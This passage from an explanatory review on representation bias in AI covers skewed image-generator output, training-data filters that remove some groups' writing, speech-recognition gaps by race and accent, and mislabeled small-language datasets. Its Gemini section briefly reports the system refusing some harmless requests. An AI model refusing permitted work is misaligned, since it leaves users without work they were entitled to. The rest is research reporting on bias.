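Companies tried to fix the problem without waiting for better data. OpenAI added measures to DALL·E that made its pictures of people more varied, and when Bianchi and colleagues asked it for pictures of people in different occupations, they found a range of skin tones and both men and women. But DALL·E still produced other stereotypes. It showed more worn houses beside African men than beside American men, and when asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed her listening to somebody else.

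One method is to rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it, such as by changing "a doctor" to "a South Asian woman who is a doctor". In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) noticed OpenAI changing their test prompts this way. They suggest that this may explain why OpenAI's pictures favoured women. In one set, all the data scientists were female.

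Such a correction went badly wrong in Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users who asked it for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. It also produced Black Founding Fathers of the United States and female popes. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also begun refusing some harmless requests. Google began restoring pictures of people in late August, using a newer model.

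A rule to show varied people works when the request is for a doctor, because a doctor can be anyone, but it causes errors when the request is for a particular army in a particular year, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two. Google did not publish the details of its tuning, so outsiders don't know exactly what it changed. But the errors look like the result of applying an instruction regardless of context to a model whose associations remained the same.

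The pictures were harmful as well as absurd. In Corvi and colleagues' terms, they erased a difference that matters, since depicting the Nazi army as racially mixed hides whom the Nazis persecuted. Switching the feature off solved the immediate problem, much as Google's quick changes to its AI Overviews did in August 2026, but it left the generator no better at depicting history accurately.

### What people in Ghana, Nigeria and India reported

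Most tests of image generators use American job categories and American ideas of race. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, asked students at four universities to find failures relating to their own surroundings. The universities are in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. Each prompt produced 12 pictures from several unnamed generators. The students submitted 26,139 pictures that they considered harmful, with explanations.

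In many of the failures, the generators replaced something local with something better known in the West. Requests for vada pav, an Indian potato fritter in a bun, produced burgers and French fries. The Hindu goddess Saraswati was drawn with a guitar instead of a veena, the stringed instrument she traditionally plays. A student in Ghana asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery, meaning a member of the Ewe people of Ghana and neighbouring countries. The generator drew a white man operating on a sheep, apparently because "ewe" is also the English word for a female sheep.

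Other images replaced one part of Indian culture with another. A performer of Yakshagana, a dance drama from Karnataka, appeared as a generic classical dancer without the distinctive costume and make-up. A request for Diwali produced scenes from Holi, a different Hindu festival. "Bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian weddings, and "Gods worshipped in India" produced only Hindu images. A dataset could therefore contain many pictures labelled "Indian" and still misrepresent most of India.

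The students also reported regional stereotypes. South Indian street vendors were almost always dark-skinned, and images of men from Pakistan and Kashmir included violence. A prompt for an Indian child playing at a construction site produced an image of the child working there. Local streets, homes and workplaces often looked poor and dirty when nothing in the prompt called for it. Rastogi and colleagues add that this happened even when a prompt signalled high social status, but their example, a boy on his way to study physics at high school, hardly implies wealth.

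These reports can't show how often generators fail. The students were looking for failures, and nobody recorded how many acceptable pictures they passed over. Rastogi and colleagues name families of models, such as Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, but not versions, so some of the faults may come from old models. The themes come from comments that accompanied about 15% of submissions, almost none of them from Nigeria, and a language model did the first sorting.

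Some complaints concern images that matched the prompt. One student requested a picture of a Hindu man eating beef and was offended by the result. The issue in that case is whether the system should refuse such a request, which has little to do with how well the training data cover India.

Under-representation is a plausible cause of the replacements. Presumably few captions on the English-language web use "Ewe" for a person, and Girrbach and colleagues found that several non-Western groups are only a small part of LAION. The needless poverty in generated images is harder to explain by under-representation alone. If a large share of the captioned photographs of African and Indian towns come from news reports and charities, adding more photographs from those sources would repeat the stereotype. Nobody has tested either explanation by changing the training data.

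### What has improved in current generators

Some image generators now show a better gender balance in pictures of occupations. *BAFIS* (2026) found equal numbers of men and women in pictures from DALL·E 3, and more women than men in those from FLUX.1-dev, an open model. Midjourney 6.1 still produced more than 55% men. The study also found no exaggeration of gender imbalances relative to German employment statistics, whereas earlier comparisons with American figures had found considerable exaggeration.

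But newer versions are not always better. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, listed here from oldest to newest.

| Version | Men, % | White people, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0 | 56.7 |
| 2.1 | 77.3 | 57.1 |
| XL | 81.0 | 60.7 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1 | 62.0 |

Some errors went against stereotypes. Only 17% of the teachers and 22% of the social workers drawn by version 2.1 were women, although most people in both jobs in the United States are women. The older versions seem to draw a man unless an occupation is very strongly associated with women. In a small comparison on five occupations, 68.5% of the people drawn by OpenAI's GPT-image-1 were men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions.

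Gupta and Brown made all their Stable Diffusion pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height that XL was designed for, which may have affected XL's results. *BiasIG* (2026) instead found XL and several related models fairly balanced by sex but not by race. Different prompts and scoring methods could explain the disagreement, and a single percentage for "gender bias" will not resolve it. In Gupta and Brown's own study, version 3 Medium was the most sensitive to small changes in wording.

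Results are less encouraging for prompts that don't mention an occupation. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) requested 1,600 photorealistic pictures from each of two leading commercial models, as they stood in January 2026. The table shows the percentage of women.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| a person | 99.0 | 36.2 |
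| an individual | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| someone | 99.5 | 72.5 |

Women made up 61.5% of the people in the two models' combined output, a mild imbalance only because the models were heavily skewed in opposite directions. The two companies probably train on much of the same public web data, so this difference suggests that private data or later training has a large effect.

The two models' results on race were similar, with a classifier labelling 96% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 97% of those in GPT's as white. Gemini depicted no Black people in 1,600 pictures, and GPT depicted 38. Nearly 90% of GPT's people had one of the two lightest skin types on a six-point scale. Gemini's skin tones were darker, though visible make-up may account for part of the difference.

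Two years after Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers, its successor drew almost only white people when prompts didn't specify race. Balestrio used the developer versions of both models, and consumer apps may rewrite prompts to add variety. If so, the result shows what the models draw without that correction. The caption habits that Seshadri and colleagues found may explain the result. If people mention race in captions mostly when the person isn't white, a prompt that leaves race out will resemble the captions of white people. This is a guess, since neither company has released its training data.

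*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared how attractive people look in images from 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney 8. The prompts specified race or nationality but never mentioned looks. Programs trained on human ratings scored the faces for attractiveness. In every generator, both main programs gave higher scores to faces from prompts for white people than to faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people.

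A bias toward white faces in the two scoring programs could explain only part of the gap. On photographs of real people, the programs scored white faces 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations higher than Black faces. On generated faces, the gaps were 0.61 and 0.74. The generators therefore seem to beautify white people more than Black people.

According to the programs, Midjourney's faces moved closer to ordinary photographs between versions 6 and 8, but according to human raters, the newer version beautified people more. On a seven-point scale, the raters' average was 0.97 points higher for version 6 than for photographs, and 1.62 points higher for version 8. Alvero and colleagues trust the human ratings more on this question, which is sensible because the programs' results match people's ratings only moderately well. But their evidence about race comes mainly from the programs.

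They also tested how such pictures affect the people who see them, which few studies in this field do. In a simulated hiring task, 570 Americans assessed job applicants with photographs. Participants who had seen AI-generated faces among the applicants rated the same real candidates as less trustworthy and less suitable than participants who had not, and recommended fewer of them for interview. Retouched photographs of real people had no such effect. The researchers had picked generated faces that people found especially attractive, so typical ones might have a smaller effect.

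## Data filters that remove some groups' writing before training

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before training a language model. They have good reason to remove spam, pornography and repeated boilerplate, which make up much of the web, but their filters also remove more of some groups' writing than of others'. Researchers can measure these losses fairly directly by running the same filters on the same text, but the effect on the finished model is harder to establish.

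### From web crawl to training set

Most large text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used English dataset made from the April 2019 crawl. Just over half of its pages came from servers in the United States. For every 100 US pages, there were about three from India and far fewer than one from Pakistan, Nigeria or the Philippines, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites rent servers abroad, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

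A program then estimates which language each page is in. C4 kept only pages that the program scored as at least 99% likely to be English. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb, a newer open dataset, sets the threshold at 65%. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of Common Crawl's pages pass. An English page can fail if it also contains another language or many unfamiliar names.

Simple rules remove text that looks like menus or fragments. C4 dropped every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark and every page with fewer than five sentences, so it would remove all the writing of anyone who leaves out closing punctuation. Rules written for English can also fail on other languages. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic AI system, shows a high-quality Arabic article that one of C4's filters rejected.

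Blocklists remove pages that come from listed websites or contain listed words, including health advice that uses the word "sex". Quality classifiers score how closely a page resembles text the developer considers good. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated sample pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. That classifier could easily reject a well-written page about somebody's family.

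Developers also remove near-identical pages. If much of a group's writing online consists of copies of the same songs or religious texts, this step could remove much of that writing. This is a guess, because the main audits of filters did not test it.

Small differences at each step add up. Suppose four filters run in a row, and each passes 95% of the text from group A that reaches it but only 80% of the text from group B. The shares that survive are

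A: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 81%

B: 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 41%

If group B wrote 5% of the original text, it wrote only about 2.6% of what is left.

Real filters may reject some of the same pages. If each of the four passes 80% of B's original text when tested alone, the share that passes all four could range from 20%, if they all reject different pages, to 80%, if they all reject the same ones. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *AboutMe* that they tested filters one at a time, although developers combine them. Most audits also test filters one at a time, so they can't establish the total loss.

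### The C4 blocklist

Dodge and colleagues compared three versions of C4 to see what its filters had removed.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents that reached it but 21% of the text, because a single listed word was enough to delete a whole document and a long document is more likely to contain one. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. Wrongly blocking a word there hides one suggestion from a user, but in C4 it could delete a long medical article.

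The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

To find out which identities the blocklist affected most, they calculated a score for each of 22 identity terms. It is equivalent to

score = log (share of documents with the term that the list removed / share of all documents that it removed)

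The highest scores went to "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". These scores rank the terms but don't directly give the percentage of pages removed. The high score for "heterosexual" suggests that the list removed discussion of sexuality in general. It probably still removed more of gay people's writing, because straight people seldom need to mention their orientation.

The researchers also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove. But the sample is small, and it doesn't show what share of all harmless pages about gay people the list removed.

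The differences by dialect were larger. The researchers classified the documents by dialect, using the kind of program that Sap and colleagues had used on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of documents classed as African American English, 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. In the final dataset, 97.8% of documents were classed as white-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English.

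The program was trained on tweets, and later work casts doubt on how well it identifies dialect on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the program had assigned a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those with a probability of at least 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

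The 42% therefore partly reflects the loss of spam and pages about music. That loss isn't the whole explanation, because a separate program that looks for the dialect's grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running", found every one less often after the blocklist than before. Still, the blocklist explains little of the dialect's overall scarcity. Deas and colleagues found that the dialect made up only 0.11% of documents even without the blocklist, so most of the shortage must come from the choice of sources or from other filters.

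The African American English that remained in C4 after filtering was often unlike how people speak. About 12% of the texts identified as African American English shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers thought 51% of the texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Removing the blocklist would restore more of this material along with the genuine writing. The unfiltered version had more texts that the native speakers considered stereotyped or inappropriate, though they hardly agreed on which texts those were.

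### Whose writing counts as high quality

OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. The classifier weighted each word or short phrase by which kind of text it tended to appear in, added up the weights, and converted the total into a probability that the page was high quality. Pages with higher probabilities were more likely to enter the training set.

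Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They then matched 968 of the schools to census and education data. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places had higher average scores, as did larger schools.

Each factor had a modest effect when the others were held constant. Doubling local home values raised the average score by about one percentage point, as did a 14-point increase in the share of people living in urban areas or a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. But these advantages tend to occur together. Suppose one school is in a wholly urban county and another in a wholly rural one. The urban school also has four times as many students, homes nearby cost four times as much, and 60%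 of local adults have degrees instead of 15%. The regression predicts a gap of

6.9 + 1.2 + 2.0 + 2.7 = 12.8 percentage points

The factors studied explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and public schools scored slightly higher than private ones. An article's topic mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The classifier may therefore disadvantage poorer and rural students largely because their newspapers cover different subjects in a different style.

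This is harder to defend because the score doesn't measure good writing. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored no differently from those of reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the score correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction. The classifier measures resemblance to its reference texts, which can be useful, but "quality" is a misleading name for it.

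Lucy and colleagues examined a wider range of writers by collecting 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creator. They ran ten filters on another page from each site. Where a filter had no fixed cut-off, they usually simulated removing the 10% of pages with the lowest scores. At that cut-off, a classifier trained on Wikipedia removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" or a dental assistant. One trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 31% of home inspectors' pages. When the researchers instead kept only the 10% of pages it scored highest, 43% of game developers' pages remained.

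Pages linked to less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on the quality classifiers, though the relationship was weak. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, most filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages. A widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, partly because companies' pages contained more lists and repetition.

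Language filters had a clearer geographical skew. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages associated with East Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages included a translation, and others contained local names that the filter did not recognise as English. Asian pages still had the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic and length. The study probably understates the problem, because it first excluded pages that another language filter rated less than 50% likely to be English.

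### Filtering pictures by their captions

Datasets of captioned pictures are filtered in a similar way, often using the CLIP matching scores that LAION's makers used. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the standard CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a project for comparing ways to build such datasets. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

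Captions containing "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" failed the filter more often than those with other identity words, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive text. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, software classed 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the group that starts with fewer pictures also loses a larger share of them. Older women's pictures passed less often than older men's, but among the young, males' pictures passed less often.

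The results for race don't fit the pattern. Pictures that CLIP associated with Black people passed the filter most often, followed by those it associated with Latino and white people, and then those it associated with Asian people. These labels are rough because they come partly from CLIP.

Language made a larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of the pairs and 48% of them passed, which raised their share after filtering to about 57%. CLIP learned from English captions, so it can't reliably score a Thai caption, even one that describes the picture perfectly.

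Some websites may have better captions, and Hong and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't prove that a person's group caused a picture to fail the filter. The filters also missed much of what they should have caught. From their sample, the researchers estimate that over six million of the 12.8 billion pairs in the full collection contain sexually explicit text, even after a filter meant to remove such material, and that several hundred thousand of those would also pass the CLIP filter.

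### Filters behind newer models

The problem persists in more recent open datasets. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American English and white mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the African American English texts lower average scores, which made those texts more likely to be removed. African American English made up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a share about 30 times smaller. FineWeb-Edu was made by applying one more classifier to FineWeb, so that classifier is the likely cause. These counts rely on the same dialect-detection program as the C4 audit and share its weaknesses.

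Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted how often pages from August 2024 mentioned people with entries in the database Wikidata. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries or from certain minorities in Western ones. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of the seven filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
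|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, popular web links | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm makes women scarcer in the data. Part of that loss is intended, since the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor. Quality classifiers removed far more text, and more of it was about men. If the word list and the Wikipedia classifier acted independently, a developer who used both would keep about 83% of the mentions of Western men and 84% of those of Western women.

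The same study shows that quality classifiers cannot replace filters for abusive text. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that other filters had marked as harmful. The classifier based on popular links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those marked as harmful.

*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) tried to establish where the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 came from. Web addresses indicated a region for only about a quarter of them. Even the labels the researchers trusted most matched the region declared in the page's own code only 41% of the time, among pages where they could compare the two. The researchers audited only the documents that remained after filtering. But if a page's origin is this hard to determine, developers can't easily check whether a filter treats regions equally.

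Much less is known about closed models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and some other models didn't describe any filter for harmful text. Google's Gemini report said only that the company removed harmful content according to its own policies. Outsiders don't know which word lists, classifiers or thresholds these companies used, or whether they checked the effects on different groups. Díaz, Dev and colleagues note in *SoUnD Framework* that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their data and their methods for detecting bias. This documentation need not include the discarded text, which an audit like Dodge and colleagues' requires.

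### What filtering gains and costs

The case for filtering is strong. Without it, a model would train on pornography, abuse and many copies of privacy policies. Careful selection seems to help even when text is limited. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models learned more from several passes through a small, high-quality set than from one pass through a larger, less filtered one. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), accuracy was 6% higher with the highest-quality data than with the lowest.

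But those gains depend on what the tests measure. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and academic knowledge, while models trained on a more conversational dataset did better on two tests of common sense. Deas and colleagues point out that standard tests are unlikely to contain African American English. A developer who chooses filters by their effect on test scores could therefore discard nearly all text in the dialect without seeing the scores drop.

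The best evidence that these filters do harm comes from models that learn from captioned pictures. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP-based quality filters disproportionately removed material from a range of cultures, and that the resulting bias persisted even with 100 billion examples. Expanding the unfiltered data to that size barely improved results on the usual Western tests but clearly improved them on tests of cultural diversity. The extra data had no effect on the models' stereotyped associations. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which keeping only English captions raised scores on Western tests but made models worse at understanding other cultures and at serving poorer groups.

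There is less evidence for text models. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite work by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity, presumably because they had seen fewer examples. That could harm the groups most often targeted by abuse. But the audits of C4, school newspapers, personal websites and African American English did not involve training models with and without the missing text. Researchers could test the blocklist directly by training one model on each published version of C4, with the same amount of text, and comparing the models on African American English and on questions about gay people.

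The sources a filter keeps may also affect how a model portrays people. Dodge and colleagues asked a model built on one trained on C4 to choose between members of two ethnic groups in questions such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that filters could alter a model's stereotypes by changing the mix of news sources, even if every group is mentioned as often as before.

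Dodge and colleagues recommend abandoning word blocklists. A classifier that considers context would keep more medical and legal pages, but it could have the same bias against dialect as comment filters trained on raters' labels. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests filtering different groups' data to different degrees. For example, a developer could lower the threshold for English pages from East Asia until they pass as often as those from Northern Europe. The developer would first have to know where each page came from, and the lower threshold would let in more spam if the East Asian pages contain more of it.

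## Speech and language models for dialects and small languages

Speech recognisers turn recordings into text for captions, dictation, voice assistants and medical notes. They make more errors with some accents and dialects than with others, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no recogniser at all. The usual explanation is that these accents, dialects and languages are under-represented in training data, and some of the evidence for this is fairly direct. A dataset may also list a small language but contain almost no material in it.

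### Error rates for Black and white Americans

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They compared each transcript with one made by a person, using the standard measure:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the person said. If someone says "my brother called her on Sunday" and the program writes "my brother called on some day", it has left out "her", replaced "Sunday" with "some" and added "day". That makes three errors in six words, an error rate of 50%.

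The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser did best (27% and 15%) and Apple's worst (45% and 23%). The averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript is useless once its error rate passes 50%, then the transcripts were useless for 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of white speakers.

Recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which worked out which words the sounds might be, with a language model, which estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the fault in each. The recognisers' transcripts included 98% to 99% of the words that Black or white speakers used, so vocabulary was not the problem. Because the companies' language models were private, the researchers tested three public ones, including GPT-2. GPT-2 rated "he a pastor", a normal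 sentence in African American English, as much less predictable than "he's a pastor". Overall, though, all three models predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers', partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

The remaining possible cause was the acoustic model. The researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both said. Averaged over the five companies, the error rate on these phrases was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The gap is smaller in percentage points than in the full interviews, but the ratio is about the same. Differences in grammar or vocabulary can't explain this gap, because both speakers said the same words.

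The researchers also counted features of African American pronunciation and grammar in 150 clips and divided by the number of words.

| Interview site | Speakers | Median error rate, % | Dialect features per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | Black | 31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | white | 18 | – |
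| Humboldt County, California | white | 15 | – |

Comparing identical phrases controls for the words but not for differences between the recordings. All the white speakers were in California and all the Black speakers in the East, and the Princeville interviews came from cassette tapes made in 2004. Washington and Rochester make a cleaner comparison because both sets are digital recordings of Black speakers from 2016. The recognisers did worse in Washington, where people used more of the dialect, so the dialect probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though it is hard to say how much.

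Dialect use may also account for differences between men and women. The error rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, and the men in the sample used more dialect features. However, *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites a study of four American dialects in which women who spoke minority dialects had the worst results. Neither result establishes a general fact about Black men or women.

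Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. They could not check, because the companies did not disclose that data.

### Whether newer recognisers have closed the gap

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this problem fades as companies train larger models on more speech. They ran the test on 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of recordings of accented English. For each set, they compared the accent with the highest average error rate to mainstream American English or, in one set, standard southern British English.

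The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the British and Irish set, it had started to grow again, and for the newest system it was as wide as the average for the whole period.

Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. The technical reports for these systems describe 61 evaluations on English datasets, only 12 of which considered accents at all. A developer who makes a new model worse at mainstream American English will notice before release, but may never learn that it has become worse at Ugandan English. Consistent with this, when a later system did worse than an earlier one, it usually lost more accuracy on the minority accent. In the most extreme case, the error rate for speakers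 of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points from a version of OpenAI's Whisper to Meta's MMS.

That comparison exaggerates what users experienced. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,100 languages and reported that Whisper beat it on some English tests, so few people can have replaced one with the other. Using the accent with the worst results in each set also maximizes the gaps, and with only 16 systems, the statistical test could miss a modest improvement. The study does show that newer systems haven't reliably closed the gap. Most of its speakers learned English as a second language, so it doesn't update Koenecke and colleagues' figures.

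Other evidence suggests the racial gap persisted beyond the recognisers of 2020. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on conversations between American patients and their home-visit nurses. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking for nurses, all four systems, including Whisper, did significantly worse for Black patients. The gaps were widest for emotional and social language, which nurses need to judge how a patient is coping.

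In Africa, speech recognition error rates vary by country and by what people are saying. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average error rates as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but many systems exceeded 25% for West and North African accents. Most systems exceeded 40% on African names, numbers and spoken banking commands, and getting a person's name wrong is a small way of misrepresenting them.

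The most direct evidence about the cause comes from Jamaica. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a system for Caribbean emergency calls, reports work by Madden and colleagues, who collected about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois. Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89% on Patois, while a smaller version of Whisper given further training on Patois had a rate of 30%. Errors fell after the training data changed, even though the model was smaller. Some of the improvement may be in spelling, because Patois has no standard spelling and this measure counts the right word in English spelling as an error.

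Madden and colleagues also fitted a formula for the error rate, where M is the size of the model and D the amount of training data:

word error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Doubling the data cuts the error by 17% (a factor of 2^(−0.269), or 0.83), and doubling the model size cuts it by 16%. The two are nearly equal by this formula, although *TRIDENT* concludes that more data helps more than a bigger model. The formula also implies that halving the error through data alone would take about 13 times as many recordings, which would be hard to obtain for a language whose first substantial collection was 43 hours long.

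Errors like these also affect how people see themselves. African Americans interviewed for *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) felt othered when a speech recogniser got their words wrong. Chien and Danks want researchers to measure this kind of effect, and it is a reason to count some recognition errors as representational harm as well as poor service. Perfect transcription would not remove all the harm, because Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice against the dialect in language models.

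### Datasets with hardly any of the language in them

English dialects share much with a well-supported language, but models for small languages depend on whatever text developers can find. In the early 2020s, several public datasets seemed to offer such text for a hundred languages or more. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had 51 volunteers read samples from five of these datasets, usually 100 lines for each language. The volunteers marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. In the three datasets that pair sentences with translations, they also marked wrong translations.

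| Dataset | Correct if every language counts equally, % | Correct if languages count by size, % | Samples with no correct line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translations) | 29 | 54 | 7 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl (translations) | 76 | 83 | 0 of 21 |
| WikiMatrix (translations) | 24 | 51 | 1 of 20 |
| OSCAR | 87 | 99 | 7 of 51 |
| mC4 | 72 | 93 | 0 of 48 |

In 15 of the 205 samples, no line was correct. One "translation" into Tswana was a product code, and a line labelled as Zazaki, a language of eastern Turkey, was in Irish. The two columns of percentages differ for the same reason that average error can hide a small group's errors. A sentence picked at random from OSCAR has a 99% chance of being correct because most of its sentences are in big languages, but the volunteers found no correct sentences for seven of its languages.

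The percentages are rough because one person rated each line, and some raters did not speak the language and worked from dictionaries. The percentages also don't describe the datasets as a whole, because the volunteers concentrated on the smallest collections. But Kreutzer and colleagues told the raters to be lenient, so the true quality could easily be lower.

Much of the trouble comes from the programs that guess which language a page is in. Suppose a web crawl contains a billion sentences, of which 10,000 are in a certain small language. A program recognises all 10,000, but it also wrongly assigns only one in every 10,000 other sentences to that language. That adds about 100,000 mistakes, so only 9% of the 110,000 sentences collected are in the right language. The same error rate would do no noticeable damage to the French collection, because the crawl contains far more French.

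Speech data can also be labelled with the wrong language. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper reported that the model translated Welsh unexpectedly badly, given about 9,000 hours of supposedly Welsh training data. Most of that data was English that a program had mistaken for Welsh.

Finding these problems took no special skills, since even a person who speaks no Tswana can see that a product code isn't a sentence. Developers mostly hadn't looked because they judged the datasets by how well the resulting models performed, and they tested those models largely in bigger languages. OSCAR's developers, for example, tested models in five of its 166 languages, and all five were national or regional languages with millions of speakers.

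### Wikipedias full of machine translation

Developers often treat Wikipedia as a safe source, and for a small language it may be one of the largest bodies of text online. In September 2025 Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that many small-language editions were full of faulty machine translation. Volunteers working on four African languages told him that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Many of the people who posted them did not speak the language and apparently thought they were helping.

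A translation program trained on little text can produce bad Greenlandic, which somebody posts on Wikipedia and a developer collects to train the next program, which can then repeat the errors. A few thousand bad articles would be a tiny share of the billions of pages in English, but they could be a large part of the Greenlandic text used to train a model.

That month, Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the committee's reasons. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were very short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translators had produced nonsense at first, and tools such as Google Translate later produced more. Only one administrator, who had academic training in the language, was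 left to delete it. The remaining articles were to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps editions that are not yet ready.

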